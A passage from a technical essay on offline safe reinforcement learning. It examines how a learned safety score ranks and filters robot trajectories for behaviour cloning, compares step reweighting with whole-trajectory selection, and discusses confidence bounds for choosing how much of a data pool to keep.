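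A mean has another weakness when episodes differ in length, because it reflects harm per step while a budget limits total harm. With a budget of 25, a 100-step episode with a total cost of 10 is safe and a 1,000-step episode with a total cost of 30 is not, but the short episode has more than three times the cost per step and would probably score worse. Most episodes in these experiments have a fixed length, which hides the problem. The exception is DroneRun, a task from BulletSafetyGym (another simulated suite in DSRL), where episodes can end early. The score had almost no correlation with episode length there (0.13). This rules out a simple bias toward short or long episodes on that task, but the score could still reflect cost per step rather than total cost.

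### Low cost or just low return?

The score ranks trajectories by cost, though more accurately on some tasks than others. The table gives the rank correlation between score and cost over each full pool. A perfect safety score would have a correlation of −1.

| Family | Correlation of score with cost | Correlation of score with return |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | −0.72 to −0.90 | −0.36 to +0.22 |
| Goal | −0.65 to −0.75 | −0.56 to −0.79 |
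| Button | −0.55 to −0.64 | −0.44 to −0.53 |
| Circle | −0.70 and −0.93 | −0.90 and −0.95 |

On PointGoal1 and both Circle tasks, the score is more closely related to return than to cost. Cost and return rise together in these pools, so any safety score will tend to favour low returns. But a network could also get many comparisons right by learning to recognise a robot that isn't achieving much.

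To test this, Haroon and Fleming kept the trajectories with the lowest returns and compared them with a value-based selection of the same size. Policies cloned from the lowest-return trajectories exceeded the budget on four of the five velocity tasks, with average costs from 48 to 189, while the value-based clones stayed at about 20 or below on those four. On PointGoal2, the average cost was 44 for the lowest-return clones and 20 for the value-based clones. The value clearly captures more than low return on these tasks. There is no sign of this on the Circle tasks, where the lowest-return clones had average costs of 4 and 71, against 10 and 89 for the value-based clones. The difference on PointCircle2 is uncertain because results varied widely between runs.

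A correlation over the whole pool also gives little information about the highest scores, which matter most for filtering. Haroon and Fleming report that the very top of the ranking is unreliable, which is one reason the strictest cut-off they try to certify keeps the top 15 per cent.

### Adding the action

Because V(s) ignores the action, it can only detect harm that shows up in the states. It fails completely in the corridor described earlier, where the state is just the step number. The expert and the careless walker pass through identical states there, so they get identical scores regardless of the number of comparisons.

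An action-conditioned value, Q(s, a), also takes the action as input, so it could separate the two walkers. Haroon and Fleming trained one with the same loss and tried it on five tasks. On HalfCheetah, PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarButton1, cost stayed within budget and reward was similar. On Hopper, the three runs had costs of 36, 37 and 14, an average of 29, compared with the 18 they report for the state-only value over five runs. They call this difference suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence may be weaker than that, since the state-only filter averaged 33 on Hopper in the test of scoring rules.

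They prefer the state-only value because it can score a trajectory from any policy, whereas Q is only reliable for actions like those in the pool. V is also easier to inspect, since it can be mapped over the robot's surroundings without specifying an action. The first advantage matters less when the network only ranks the pool its training clips came from. All five test tasks also define cost by speed, position or contact, which the states largely reveal. Q may be the only workable choice for a pool where the harm lies in the action itself, such as a drug dose that the next recorded state doesn't reflect, but the experiments don't test Q on such a pool.

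### Scores that aim at task success

Robotics researchers have a similar problem. People of varying skill collect demonstrations by remote control, and a policy cloned from all the demonstrations copies the mistakes in them. Several recent methods score each demonstration and keep the best. These methods don't use a safety cost or budget, and most judge a demonstration by its effect on a policy.

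Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how much a policy's success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. They use influence functions, which approximate this change without retraining the policy:

1. Clone a policy from all the demonstrations, run it, and mark each run +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in those runs, estimate how much each step of a demonstration made that action more or less likely.
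3. Multiply these effects by the run's mark, add them up over the demonstration, and average over the runs.

A demonstration gets a low score if it mainly made the policy more likely to take the actions seen in failed runs. In one test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. A horizontal pull fails if another book lies on top. The demonstrations of horizontal pulls more often had a white background, so the cloned policy tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. The scores identified the demonstrations responsible, and removing them gave a much better policy.

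Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compare demonstrations with a small set of good ones. For each recorded step, they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on that step would move the policy's weights. A step's score is the similarity between its gradient and the closest matching gradient from the good demonstrations. They use the closest match because a good example of reaching is of little use for judging a grasp. Like Haroon and Fleming, they then average the scores over each trajectory. On a real robot, this worked better than selecting single steps.

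In *RoboDrop*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also compare gradients, but only with reference steps that have a similar instruction and camera image. They score each step during a first pass of training, while the policy is still changing, and average the scores over the episode. In one test, they corrupted some episodes by putting their images and actions out of sync. RoboDrop ranked a random good episode above a random corrupted one 96 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for Quality over Quantity. When they corrupted the actions directly, the figures were 99 per cent for RoboDrop and 100 per cent for Quality over Quantity.

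Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, compute their scores without a policy. Both scores are based on the finding that skilled human movement is smooth. The first breaks the robot's speed into frequencies and penalises the irregular spectrum that jitter produces. The second measures how far the path lies from a smoothed copy of itself, and treats periods with and without gripper contact separately.

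The table lists the requirements and one result for each score. The success rates come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Source | Does scoring need rollouts? | Other requirements | Success rate of the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agia and colleagues | Yes, 100 in simulation or 25 on a real robot | A trained policy | Book pulling: 44% before filtering, 84% after |
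| Lee and colleagues | Optional | A trained policy and 10 to 20 good demonstrations | Simulated can sorting: 99.2%, against 76.0% for the best rival method |
| Xu and colleagues | No | One pass of training and a clean reference set | Four real tasks: 35.0% before filtering, 63.8% after removing a fifth of the episodes |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | No | A contact signal for one of the two scores | Block pushing: 68% with all the data, 88% with half |

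The results of direct comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the data. Lee and colleagues compared their method, Quality over Quantity, with Behavior Retrieval, which selects steps that resemble good demonstrations. On a real task of grasping a banana, their policies succeeded 87 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for Behavior Retrieval. In Xu and colleagues' four real tasks the order was reversed, with 46 per cent for Quality over Quantity and 59 per cent for Behavior Retrieval. The difference may be due to the kinds of poor demonstrations in the data. The banana data contained 40 failed grasps in 100 demonstrations, while Xu and colleagues' weak episodes came from less skilled operators and many were merely clumsy.

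Lee and colleagues also measured how consistently three methods ranked the same demonstrations across random seeds. The most consistent method produced the best policies, and the least consistent produced the worst. Haroon and Fleming found that consistency did not separate safe tasks from unsafe ones. These findings are compatible because the first study compared three methods on one task, while the second compared nine tasks under one method.

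Some of these scores could be adapted to safety, although none of the four papers tries it. In CUPID, a developer could mark a run −1 when it exceeds the cost budget, but scoring would then require running a policy trained on the unfiltered pool, possibly on a real robot. The gradient methods would need no rollouts and could use trajectories within budget as their reference set. However, they would measure whether a trajectory and the safe examples teach the policy similar actions, not how much harm the trajectory contains.

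Smoothness is the least promising of the four for this purpose. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth trajectory can still be poor. A robot can also move smoothly through a forbidden area or well above a speed limit.

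## Selecting whole trajectories or reweighting single steps

A developer can average the safety value over each trajectory and drop the trajectories that score low. Alternatively, the developer could keep the whole pool and weight each recorded step during cloning by how safe its action seems, or cut the trajectories into short segments and keep the safe ones. Both alternatives discard less useful data than dropping 1,000 steps because a few are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming tried both, and the policies were usually less safe than those cloned from selected whole trajectories. They also prove that mild weights on single steps must fail in one simple environment. However, that environment is deterministic, and selecting whole trajectories has its own weakness when outcomes depend on chance.

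### Weighting each step

The standard scheme is the exponential weighting described earlier, which *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) uses to raise reward. The advantage A(s, a) of a recorded action is the return that followed it minus the return expected from that state. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ w(s, a) log π(a|s), where w(s, a) = exp(A(s, a)/β)

The sum runs over all recorded steps, and ordinary behaviour cloning sets every weight to 1. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 gives a weight of 7.4, and an advantage of −0.2 gives 0.14. With β = 1, the weights are 1.2 and 0.8, which is close to ordinary cloning.

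Haroon and Fleming apply the scheme to safety by computing the advantage from their safety value. That value does not depend on the action, so an action can gain weight only by leading to a better state. They set β to 0.1 and clip the weights at 20, which stops a few steps from dominating training.

Let μ(a|s) be the share of the pool's records at state s that contain action a. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the weighted clone chooses actions in proportion to μ(a|s) × w(s, a). The weights therefore only change the mix of actions the pool already contains at each state.

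### The corridor with weights

In the corridor described earlier, the safe action makes up 76 per cent of the records at every step, and a clone of the whole pool completes about 6 per cent of ten-step episodes without a risky step. Suppose a weighting scheme gives the safe action W times the weight of the risky one. The clone then takes the safe action with probability

p = 0.76W / (0.76W + 0.24)

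For W = 20 this is 15.2/15.44, or 0.984. The clone has to make the safe choice at every step, so the chance of a fully safe episode is p raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Steps in the corridor | Equal weights | W = 20 | W = 400 | Cloning only zero-cost trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 21% | 92% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 1 in 6 million | 45% | 100% |

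Haroon and Fleming prove that the required ratio grows in proportion to the corridor's length, so any fixed limit on it fails once the corridor is long enough. For 95 per cent of episodes to be fully safe, W must be about 61 at ten steps, 616 at 100 steps and 6,160 at 1,000 steps.

Selecting zero-cost trajectories avoids the decay because it leaves no risky actions to copy, as long as the pool contains at least one such trajectory. If a fifth of trajectories come from experts, the chance that a pool of N contains no expert trajectory is 0.8^N, or about 1 per cent for N = 20. Haroon and Fleming's simulation of the corridor with 10,000 trajectories matched these formulas.

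### What the proof covers

Selection is also a kind of weighting. A clone of the within-budget trajectories chooses actions in proportion to

μ(a|s) × P(C(τ) ≤ b | s, a)

where the second factor is the chance that a trajectory with this action at this state ends within budget. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same expression for cloning the trajectories with the highest returns. In the corridor, one risky step breaks the budget of 0, so the risky action's factor is zero and the ratio W is infinite.

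Deleting every risky step would have the same effect, since only safe actions would remain. The proof therefore rules out mild weights, but it doesn't show that whole trajectories are the right unit to select. Sharp weights can also keep the clone safe over trajectories of realistic length. If the advantage uses recorded step costs and β is 0.1, the unclipped ratio is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the clone completes 1,000 steps safely about 99 per cent of the time. Capping only large weights need not reduce the ratio to 20, because the risky action's weight can fall far below 1.

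The two methods also use different information in this comparison, since selection relies on each trajectory's true cost. A state-only safety value would help neither method here, because reweighting would give both actions the same weight and selection would give both walkers the same score, as noted earlier. Selection could still pick out the safe trajectories using budget labels.

Perfect safety also requires a budget of zero. With a budget of 2 in a ten-step corridor, the kept trajectories average 0.93 risky steps each. The clone takes risky steps at the same average rate but independently of one another, so it exceeds the budget in about 6 per cent of episodes, although every training trajectory was within it. That is still far less often than a clone of the whole pool, which would exceed the budget in 44 per cent of episodes.

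### Exact costs in the weighting scheme

Real states carry more information than a step number, so Haroon and Fleming also compared the methods on the five velocity and four Goal tasks. To test whether weighting fails only because the learned value is inaccurate, they first replaced it with values computed from the simulator's true costs. One version used the current step's cost, and another used the total future cost with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

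They also gave the scheme a stronger source of information, a network trained on true future costs that takes the action as an input. It used learned models of the environment to compare alternative actions at each state. The table gives each policy's average cost and, for comparison, that of a policy cloned from all the truly safe trajectories.

| Task | Budget | Weights from learned value | Weights from step cost | Weights from future cost | Weights from action-based predictor | Cloning safe trajectories |
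|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 0 | 235 | 297 | 0 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 7 | 24 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Ant | 20 | 0 | 169 | 251 | 5 | 6 |
| Hopper | 20 | 18 | 85 | 64 | 14 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 1 | 19 | 56 | 32 | 37 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 14 | 23 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| CarGoal2 | 25 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 39 | 16 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 22 | 35 | 33 | 32 | 13 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 50 | 84 | 74 | 50 | 21 |
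| Tasks within budget | | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

Neither set of exact state values gave a lower cost than the learned value on any task. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to true costs being zero at most steps, whereas the learned value also marks down the states around a violation and so gives earlier warning. This can't be the whole reason, because discounted future cost also rises before a violation, yet it met the budget on only one task.

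The learned value's seven successes are less impressive than they look, since its policies on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Swimmer are safe largely because they do very little. On HalfCheetah, its policy earned a reward of 544, compared with 2,596 for a policy cloned from the whole pool. The rewards were 76 against 993 on Hopper and 15 against 120 on Swimmer.

The action-based predictor did much better than the exact state values. It met the budget on four of the five velocity tasks, and on Walker2d and Ant it earned as much reward as cloning everything. Weighting single steps can therefore work when the weights reflect the later consequences of each action. On the three harder Goal tasks, however, the predictor stayed well over budget even though it used a true cost for every step. Cloning the safe trajectories met the budget on all three.

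Haroon and Fleming tried several changes to the scheme, but none fixed it. Weights based on the rank of the advantage and weights that switch a step on or off each met the budget on four of the nine tasks. Computing the advantage over five steps instead of one raised the cost on eight tasks. When they applied the exponential weights on top of a policy cloned from safe trajectories, the policy went over budget on five of the seven tasks where it had been safe.

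### Sharper weights on PointGoal1

The corridor suggests larger weight ratios should help, so Haroon and Fleming varied β and the clip. They predicted in writing that no setting would bring CarGoal2, PointGoal1 or PointGoal2 within budget. The prediction held for CarGoal2, where the average cost never fell below 29, and for PointGoal2, where it never fell below 41.

It failed on PointGoal1, which has a budget of 25:

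| Method | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step weights, β = 3 | 30.5 | 17.5 |
| Step weights, β = 0.3 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Step weights, β = 0.1 | 16.4 | 10.8 |
| Cloning the certified selection | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Cloning all safe trajectories | 12.6 | 10.4 |

Someone who only needs to meet the budget might reasonably prefer the weights with β = 0.3, which earn almost twice the reward of the certified selection. Haroon and Fleming attribute the exception to states that partly reflect the consequences of earlier actions. A robot's position and speed show whether it is heading for a hazard, so safe and risky actions lead to different states and can receive different weights.

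The results for weighting also vary between sets of runs. With β at 0.1 and the clip at 20, Walker2d's average cost was 7 in the comparison with exact values but 39 in this test, and Hopper's was 18 and 41. The same settings met the budget on seven tasks in one set and on five in the other. The two sets used different training set-ups and numbers of seeds, so they aren't a controlled comparison. The exponential formula may be less of a problem than applying it to single steps, since Haroon and Fleming later use a version of it to resample whole trajectories by return.

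### Cloning safe segments

Keeping safe segments is a compromise between weighting single steps and selecting whole trajectories. Haroon and Fleming cut the trajectories into segments, used the simulator to identify the safe ones, and cloned those. The resulting policies met the budget on two of the fifteen tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, while policies cloned from whole safe trajectories met it on twelve.

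On all ten navigation and Circle tasks, cloning safe segments led to a higher average cost than cloning the whole pool. On CarButton1, for example, the cost was 80 for the safe segments and 43 for the whole pool, against a budget of 25. The whole-pool clone was trained only once per task, so the small differences on some tasks may be noise, but removing the harmful segments clearly did not help on these tasks.

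Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, which segment selection breaks up. A more specific explanation, which they do not test, could be the timing of harm. A robot that speeds towards a hazard causes no harm until it arrives. If a segment ends just before the hazard, it counts as safe and stays in the data. Filtering then removes the segment inside the hazard, along with any example of how to get out. As a result, the clone can learn to approach hazards without learning to leave them.

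Segment selection also keeps most of an unsafe trajectory. For example, a 1,000-step trajectory with four ten-step visits to a hazard yields 33 complete 30-step segments, and the visits touch at most eight of them. At least 25 segments therefore pass as safe. Whole-trajectory selection drops them all because it counts a cost late in the episode against the steps that led to it.

This difference disappears in the corridor, where the harm occurs at the same step as the risky action, so cloning the safe segments would work perfectly. The benchmark results suggest that delayed harm is a better argument for selecting whole trajectories than the corridor proof.

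### Trajectories that were lucky

Judging actions by their outcome is reliable only if the actions determine the outcome. Suppose a warehouse robot can either cross a busy aisle or take a longer route. The longer route never has a cost. Crossing has a cost of 100 on 30 per cent of attempts and no cost otherwise, and the robot can't tell in advance which will happen. The budget is 25.

If half the pool's trajectories cross the aisle, 35 per cent of the pool are lucky crossings and 50 per cent are longer routes. Selection keeps both groups, so crossings make up 35/85, or 41 per cent, of the training data. The clone crosses at the same rate, but its crossings are not guaranteed to be lucky.

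| | Half the pool crosses | Nine tenths of the pool crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Pool trajectories over budget | 15% | 27% |
| Selected trajectories over budget | 0% | 0% |
| Selected trajectories that cross | 41% | 86% |
| Clone's episodes over budget | 12% | 26% |
| Clone's average cost | 12.4 | 25.9 |

Filtering barely improves on the unfiltered pool. When nine tenths of the trajectories cross, the clone's average cost exceeds the budget even though every trajectory in its training data was safe. A larger pool would give the same proportions.

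Weighting by the average cost of each action works better here. Crossing has an average cost of 30 and the longer route has a cost of zero, so a scheme could give the longer route 20 times the weight. A clone trained on the evenly split pool would then go over budget in about 1 per cent of episodes, and one trained on the other pool in about 9 per cent. The advantage in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* would not achieve this, because it uses the return that followed each recorded action, so a lucky crossing would get the same weight as the longer route. The benefit comes from averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes, which a developer could do for steps or for whole trajectories.

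*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows the same failure for reward. In its gambling example, one action always earns 1, and a gamble sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A policy cloned only from the episodes that earned 1 still gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −0.17.

They also tested policies that take a target return as input and copy the actions that led to it. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the best such policy won 57 per cent of games. Increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, made no difference. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average return of each action, won 70 per cent.

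Choosing a different target doesn't always solve the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, but only a fraction ε of the trajectories in the pool contain the good action. With ε = 0.1, successful trajectories with the good action make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the pool, and successful trajectories with the bad action make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent. A policy cloned from the successful trajectories therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of episodes, whereas always choosing the good action would succeed in 90 per cent.

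### How much chance selection can tolerate

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound for cloning the trajectories whose return is at or above a cut-off. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the clone's average return falls below the cut-off by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

H is the number of steps, and ε is the highest probability that a single step departs from a fixed rule for the next state and reward. At least a fraction α of the pool's trajectories from every starting state must pass the filter. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The result applies to safety filtering when low cost is treated as the reward.

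In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the clone does at least as well as the cut-off. The corridor is deterministic, so it shows trajectory selection at its best. For 1,000 steps and α = 0.2, the bound on the shortfall is 7 million times ε. It stays within 100, a tenth of the maximum return, only if ε is below about 1 in 70,000. This is the worst case, and a filter may do much better in practice, but the bound guarantees little for long episodes with even rare chance events.

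The bound allows random starting states, but its condition on α requires some safe trajectories from each of them. Selection can break this condition in the DSRL navigation tasks because of the lucky starts described earlier. A filter keeps many trajectories from easy layouts but may keep very few from hard ones, leaving the clone with few examples where it needs them most.

Later work has extended these results without overturning them. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of the same form for policies that aim for both a target return and a target cost. In this bound, α is the share of the pool's trajectories that hit both targets, so the bound is weak when the targets are a rare combination of high reward and low cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes such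 policies as reweighted versions of the recorded behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning that they can choose a gamble over a better safe action, even with infinite data.

### Averaging over luck

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER. It judges a trajectory by the average result of similar behaviour:

1. Train a network to sort trajectories into clusters. The cluster label should help to predict the agent's actions but should not help to predict how the environment responds to them.
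2. Compute the average return of each cluster.
3. Train a policy that takes this average as its target, in place of the return of any single trajectory.

The restriction on the labels keeps lucky and unlucky versions of the same behaviour together. ESPER won 81 per cent of games in the 2048 test. In the aisle example, it would ideally put all the crossings in one cluster with an average cost of 30, and a safety filter could then drop that cluster. Paster and colleagues did not test ESPER on costs. They also warn that it needs a fairly good model of the environment and that its training can be unstable.

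Haroon and Fleming's learned score might give some of the same protection. A lucky crossing passes through states that also appear in unlucky ones. If the clip comparisons give those states low values, the lucky trajectory will score badly too, whereas a budget label would count it as safe. Their experiments don't isolate this possible advantage over filtering by labels.

The benchmark gives only limited evidence either way. Paster and colleagues note that most standard tests for offline learning are nearly deterministic, including the simulated walking and running tasks that resemble DSRL's velocity tasks. The Goal tasks are more random, because the target jumps to a random place each time the robot reaches it. But the robot can sense the new position before it chooses its next action, so this randomness is less misleading than the hidden risk in the aisle. The success of whole-trajectory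 selection on DSRL may not carry over to driving on a public road or treating a patient, which involve outcomes that nobody can foresee.

### Good parts of bad trajectories

Selection also discards useful behaviour. Suppose one trajectory incurs a cost of 30 in its first half and zero in its second, and another does the reverse. With a budget of 25, both are unsafe, so a filter drops them. But if both pass through the same state at the midpoint, a learner with access to them could join their zero-cost halves into an episode with no cost.

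Methods that estimate the future value of each action can combine parts of different trajectories, because they pass information backwards through shared states. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that these methods beat cloning the highest-return trajectories on most of the standard datasets they tried, especially in mazes where a good route required parts of several recordings. For safety, the results so far favour filtering. CPQ, which estimates future costs this way, met the budget on far fewer tasks than BC-Safe.

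Filtering can succeed only if the pool contains trajectories that are safe from start to finish. If an episode has ten hazards and the recorded behaviour avoids each one half the time, independently of the others, only about one trajectory in a thousand avoids them all. In the DSRL pools, at least 9 per cent of trajectories are within budget, partly because a policy that avoids one hazard tends to avoid the others in the same episode.

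## Estimating the safe fraction and choosing how much to keep

A ranked pool still needs a cut-off. The number of safe trajectories in the pool limits how many a filter can keep without including unsafe ones. Haroon and Fleming estimate that number from the same 200 budget labels they use for certification. When they can't certify a cut-off, they use the estimate to set how many trajectories to keep.

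### How the safe fraction limits a selection

About 11 per cent of the trajectories in Hopper's pool are within budget. The table shows what a filter would keep from a pool of 1,000 trajectories with that safe fraction. The imperfect ranking is an invented example.

| Trajectories kept | Ranking | Safe | Unsafe | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 250 | Perfect | 110 | 140 | 56% |
| Top 250 | Imperfect | 100 | 150 | 60% |
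| Top 110 | Perfect | 110 | 0 | 0% |
| Top 110 | Imperfect | 77 | 33 | 30% |
| Top 80 | Imperfect | 62 | 18 | 23% |

The top quarter contains 250 trajectories, but the pool has only 110 safe ones, so at least 140 of the 250 are unsafe, however good the score. In general, if f is the safe fraction of the pool and s is the share kept, at least 1 − f/s of the kept trajectories are unsafe whenever s is larger than f. On Hopper, the smallest selection that Haroon and Fleming try to certify is the top 15 per cent. Even with a perfect ranking, about 27 per cent of that selection would be unsafe, which is above their target of 25 per cent.

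Keeping exactly 110 trajectories excludes every unsafe one only if the ranking is perfect. Each unsafe trajectory in the top 110 displaces a safe one, so the filter discards one safe trajectory for every unsafe one it keeps. Real rankings contain many such errors. The classifiers that Haroon and Fleming trained on 200 budget labels kept a share of each pool close to its safe fraction, but between 12 and 43 per cent of the trajectories they kept were unsafe.

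The safe fraction is therefore a sensible starting point for how much data to keep. A user who distrusts the ranking has a reason to keep less, as long as enough data remains for behavior cloning.

### Estimating it from labelled trajectories

Suppose a labeller judges 200 trajectories, drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 2,000, and finds 60 within budget. The estimated safe fraction is 60/200, or 0.30. Multiplying by the pool size, as in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024), gives an estimate of 600 safe trajectories.

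Another sample might have contained 52 safe trajectories or 67. To allow for this, Haroon and Fleming use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which dates from 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals*, derives it by asking which safe fractions the sample makes implausible:

1. Take a candidate value p for the safe fraction.
2. Compute the probability that a sample of 200 would contain 60 or more safe trajectories if p were the true value.
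3. Rule out p if this probability is 10 per cent or less.
4. Repeat for other values. The bound is the point below which every value is ruled out.

At the bound, the probability is exactly 10 per cent:

Σ C(200, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.10, summed from i = 60 to i = 200

Here C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i trajectories from 200. A safe fraction of 0.25 would produce 60 or more safe trajectories in only about 6 per cent of samples, so the method rules it out. Solving the equation gives a bound of about 0.26, so a filter that follows it keeps roughly 515 trajectories instead of 600. The bound drops when fewer trajectories are labelled. With 15 safe trajectories in a sample of 50, the estimate is still 0.30 but the bound is about 0.21. With 120 in a sample of 400, the bound is 0.27.

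The 90 per cent confidence level means that, over repeated samples, the bound falls below the true safe fraction at least nine times out of ten. In the remaining cases it is too high, and as Scholz points out, the user can't tell when this has happened.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is called exact because its guarantee holds for every possible safe fraction. Approximate bounds are tighter, but for some fractions their coverage can fall below the stated confidence level. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, measures how much wider exact intervals are and how many more samples they need, and notes that some regulators insist on them. Here, Wilson's approximate formula, which appears on the *Confidence intervals* page of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a bound of 0.260, which would add only about five trajectories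 to the selection.

The equation also treats the 200 trajectories as independent draws, but they are sampled without replacement from a finite pool, which makes them slightly more informative. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a fast way to compute exact intervals for this case. For the smallest pool in the main experiments, with 895 trajectories, the correction would raise the bound by about half a percentage point, so the simpler formula is slightly conservative.

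Both 0.30 and 0.26 describe the whole pool and don't depend on the score, so neither limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the selection. If the score were useless, the top 515 trajectories would be no better than a random draw, and about 360 of them would be unsafe. The lower bound guards against overestimating the number of safe trajectories, but not against ranking them badly. To check the ranking, a user has to examine the labels of trajectories above the cut-off, as the certification test does.

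### Keeping the same share of every pool

Many curation methods keep a fixed share of the data without estimating the safe fraction. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks robot demonstrations and discards a chosen fraction from the bottom of the ranking. Kulkarni and colleagues keep a chosen number of the smoothest demonstrations, and the useful number varies widely. On Transport, a simulated two-armed task, training on 50 of the 300 demonstrations gave a success rate 16 per cent better than training on all of them. On Tool Hang, keeping half the demonstrations improved the success rate by 8 per cent.

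*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the half of the samples that look least like outliers, because it assumes that at least half of any dataset is clean. On a robot picking task, the success rate rose from 54 per cent when the method kept nine tenths of the samples to 91 per cent when it kept half, and fell sharply when it kept fewer. The assumption would be far from true for a pool like Hopper's, where at least 78 per cent of the kept half would be unsafe.

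Haroon and Fleming also tested a fixed share, keeping the top quarter of every pool. The clones met the cost constraint on ten of the fifteen tasks, compared with twelve when the share kept was the estimated safe fraction. Hopper was by far the worst affected, with an average cost of 60 against a budget of 20. But its clone was also over budget with the estimated fraction, so at least two other tasks must have gone over budget to explain the drop from twelve to ten. Haroon and Fleming describe the results as close everywhere except Hopper, which suggests that those were narrow misses. A fixed quarter therefore did little harm on most of these pools, but someone with a new pool would need to estimate its safe fraction to know whether it resembled Hopper's.

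### Estimated fraction or lower bound

After a refusal, the full procedure keeps a share of the pool equal to the lower bound. The paper's short pseudocode uses the estimated fraction instead, but its main text and list of settings specify the lower bound. The full procedure also met the constraint on twelve tasks. Four of those had certificates, so the fairer comparison is on the eleven tasks without them, where each rule kept eight clones within budget. The rules disagreed only on Hopper and Swimmer.

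The table gives the average cost on those two tasks, with 95 per cent intervals over five training runs. It includes selections that match the true safe fraction, which Haroon and Fleming took from the simulator. The budget is 20 for both tasks.

| Share of the pool kept | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated safe fraction | 33 ± 31 | 15 ± 8 |
| True safe fraction | 20 ± 19 | 34 ± 25 |
| Lower bound | 3 ± 3 | 59 ± 62 |

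Hopper's result fits the counts in the first table. So few of its trajectories are safe that a selection based on an imperfect ranking soon includes unsafe ones. If a sample of 200 contained 22 safe trajectories, the estimate would be 11 per cent and the lower bound about 8 per cent. Using the lower bound instead of the estimate would cut the selection by about a quarter, removing the lowest-ranked trajectories, which are the most likely to be unsafe.

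On Swimmer, only 14.5 per cent of the trajectories kept under the lower bound were unsafe. Haroon and Fleming explain the high cost by saying that the smaller selection left out data the clone needed. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Chance variation between training runs could explain much of the rise from 15 to 59, because costs differed widely even between similar selections and the highest figure has an interval of ±62. The estimated fraction is close to the true one on average, so keeping either fraction gives selections of similar size, yet the clones had average costs of 15 and 34 respectively. Cloning every truly safe trajectory in Swimmer's pool gave 37.

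The other uncertified tasks don't favour either rule. Across all eleven, the lower bound gave a higher average cost than the estimated fraction on seven and a lower one on four, and most of the differences were small. Over all 75 runs of the full procedure, after allowing for differences between tasks, cost rose slightly with selection size (rank correlation 0.32), whereas it should fall if smaller selections generally left the clone with too little data. The main argument for the lower bound is that it is more cautious when the ranking has just failed a test. Haroon and Fleming fixed the rule in advance and acknowledge that it isn't uniformly better.

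### Relaxing the test instead

Haroon and Fleming also considered a fallback that repeats the certification test with the limit on false certificates raised from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, then keeps the largest selection that passes. A selection that exceeds the contamination target could then pass up to half the time.

Haroon and Fleming tried this on nine tasks. Swimmer's average cost fell from 59 to 18, which brought it within budget, but Hopper's rose from 3 to 44, which put it over, so the number of safe tasks did not change. Cost rose on five of the nine tasks, including PointCircle2, where it went from 87 to 113. Haroon and Fleming reject the idea because the selection would appear to have passed a test that no longer provides the protection stated in the certificate. They say the scores are not their reason.

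A user who finds the target too strict can raise it, for example from at most 25 per cent unsafe to at most 40 per cent. The certificate then makes a weaker claim about the selection, but the chance of a false certificate is still at most 10 per cent. Someone who tries several targets on the same labels should report all of them, because each attempt has its own chance of producing a false certificate.

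### The minimum size

The fallback never keeps fewer than 50 trajectories, but this minimum rarely matters in the main experiments. Even in a pool of 895 trajectories where only 9 per cent are safe, the lower bound would typically be high enough to keep nearly 60.

The minimum matters when safe trajectories are very rare. Suppose a sample of 200 from a pool of 1,000 contains only three safe trajectories. The estimate for the pool is then 15, and using the lower bound would keep about five, too few to train on. A minimum of 50 provides more data for cloning, but if the estimate is right, at least 35 of those 50 are unsafe. Collecting better data would then be more sensible than training on the selection.

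Fifty trajectories contain 50,000 steps if each is 1,000 steps long, but only 5,000 if each is 100 steps long. They may also all show the same easy route. Haroon and Fleming accept that the minimum reduces the risk of a clone trained on too little data but doesn't remove it.

### Recording an uncertified selection

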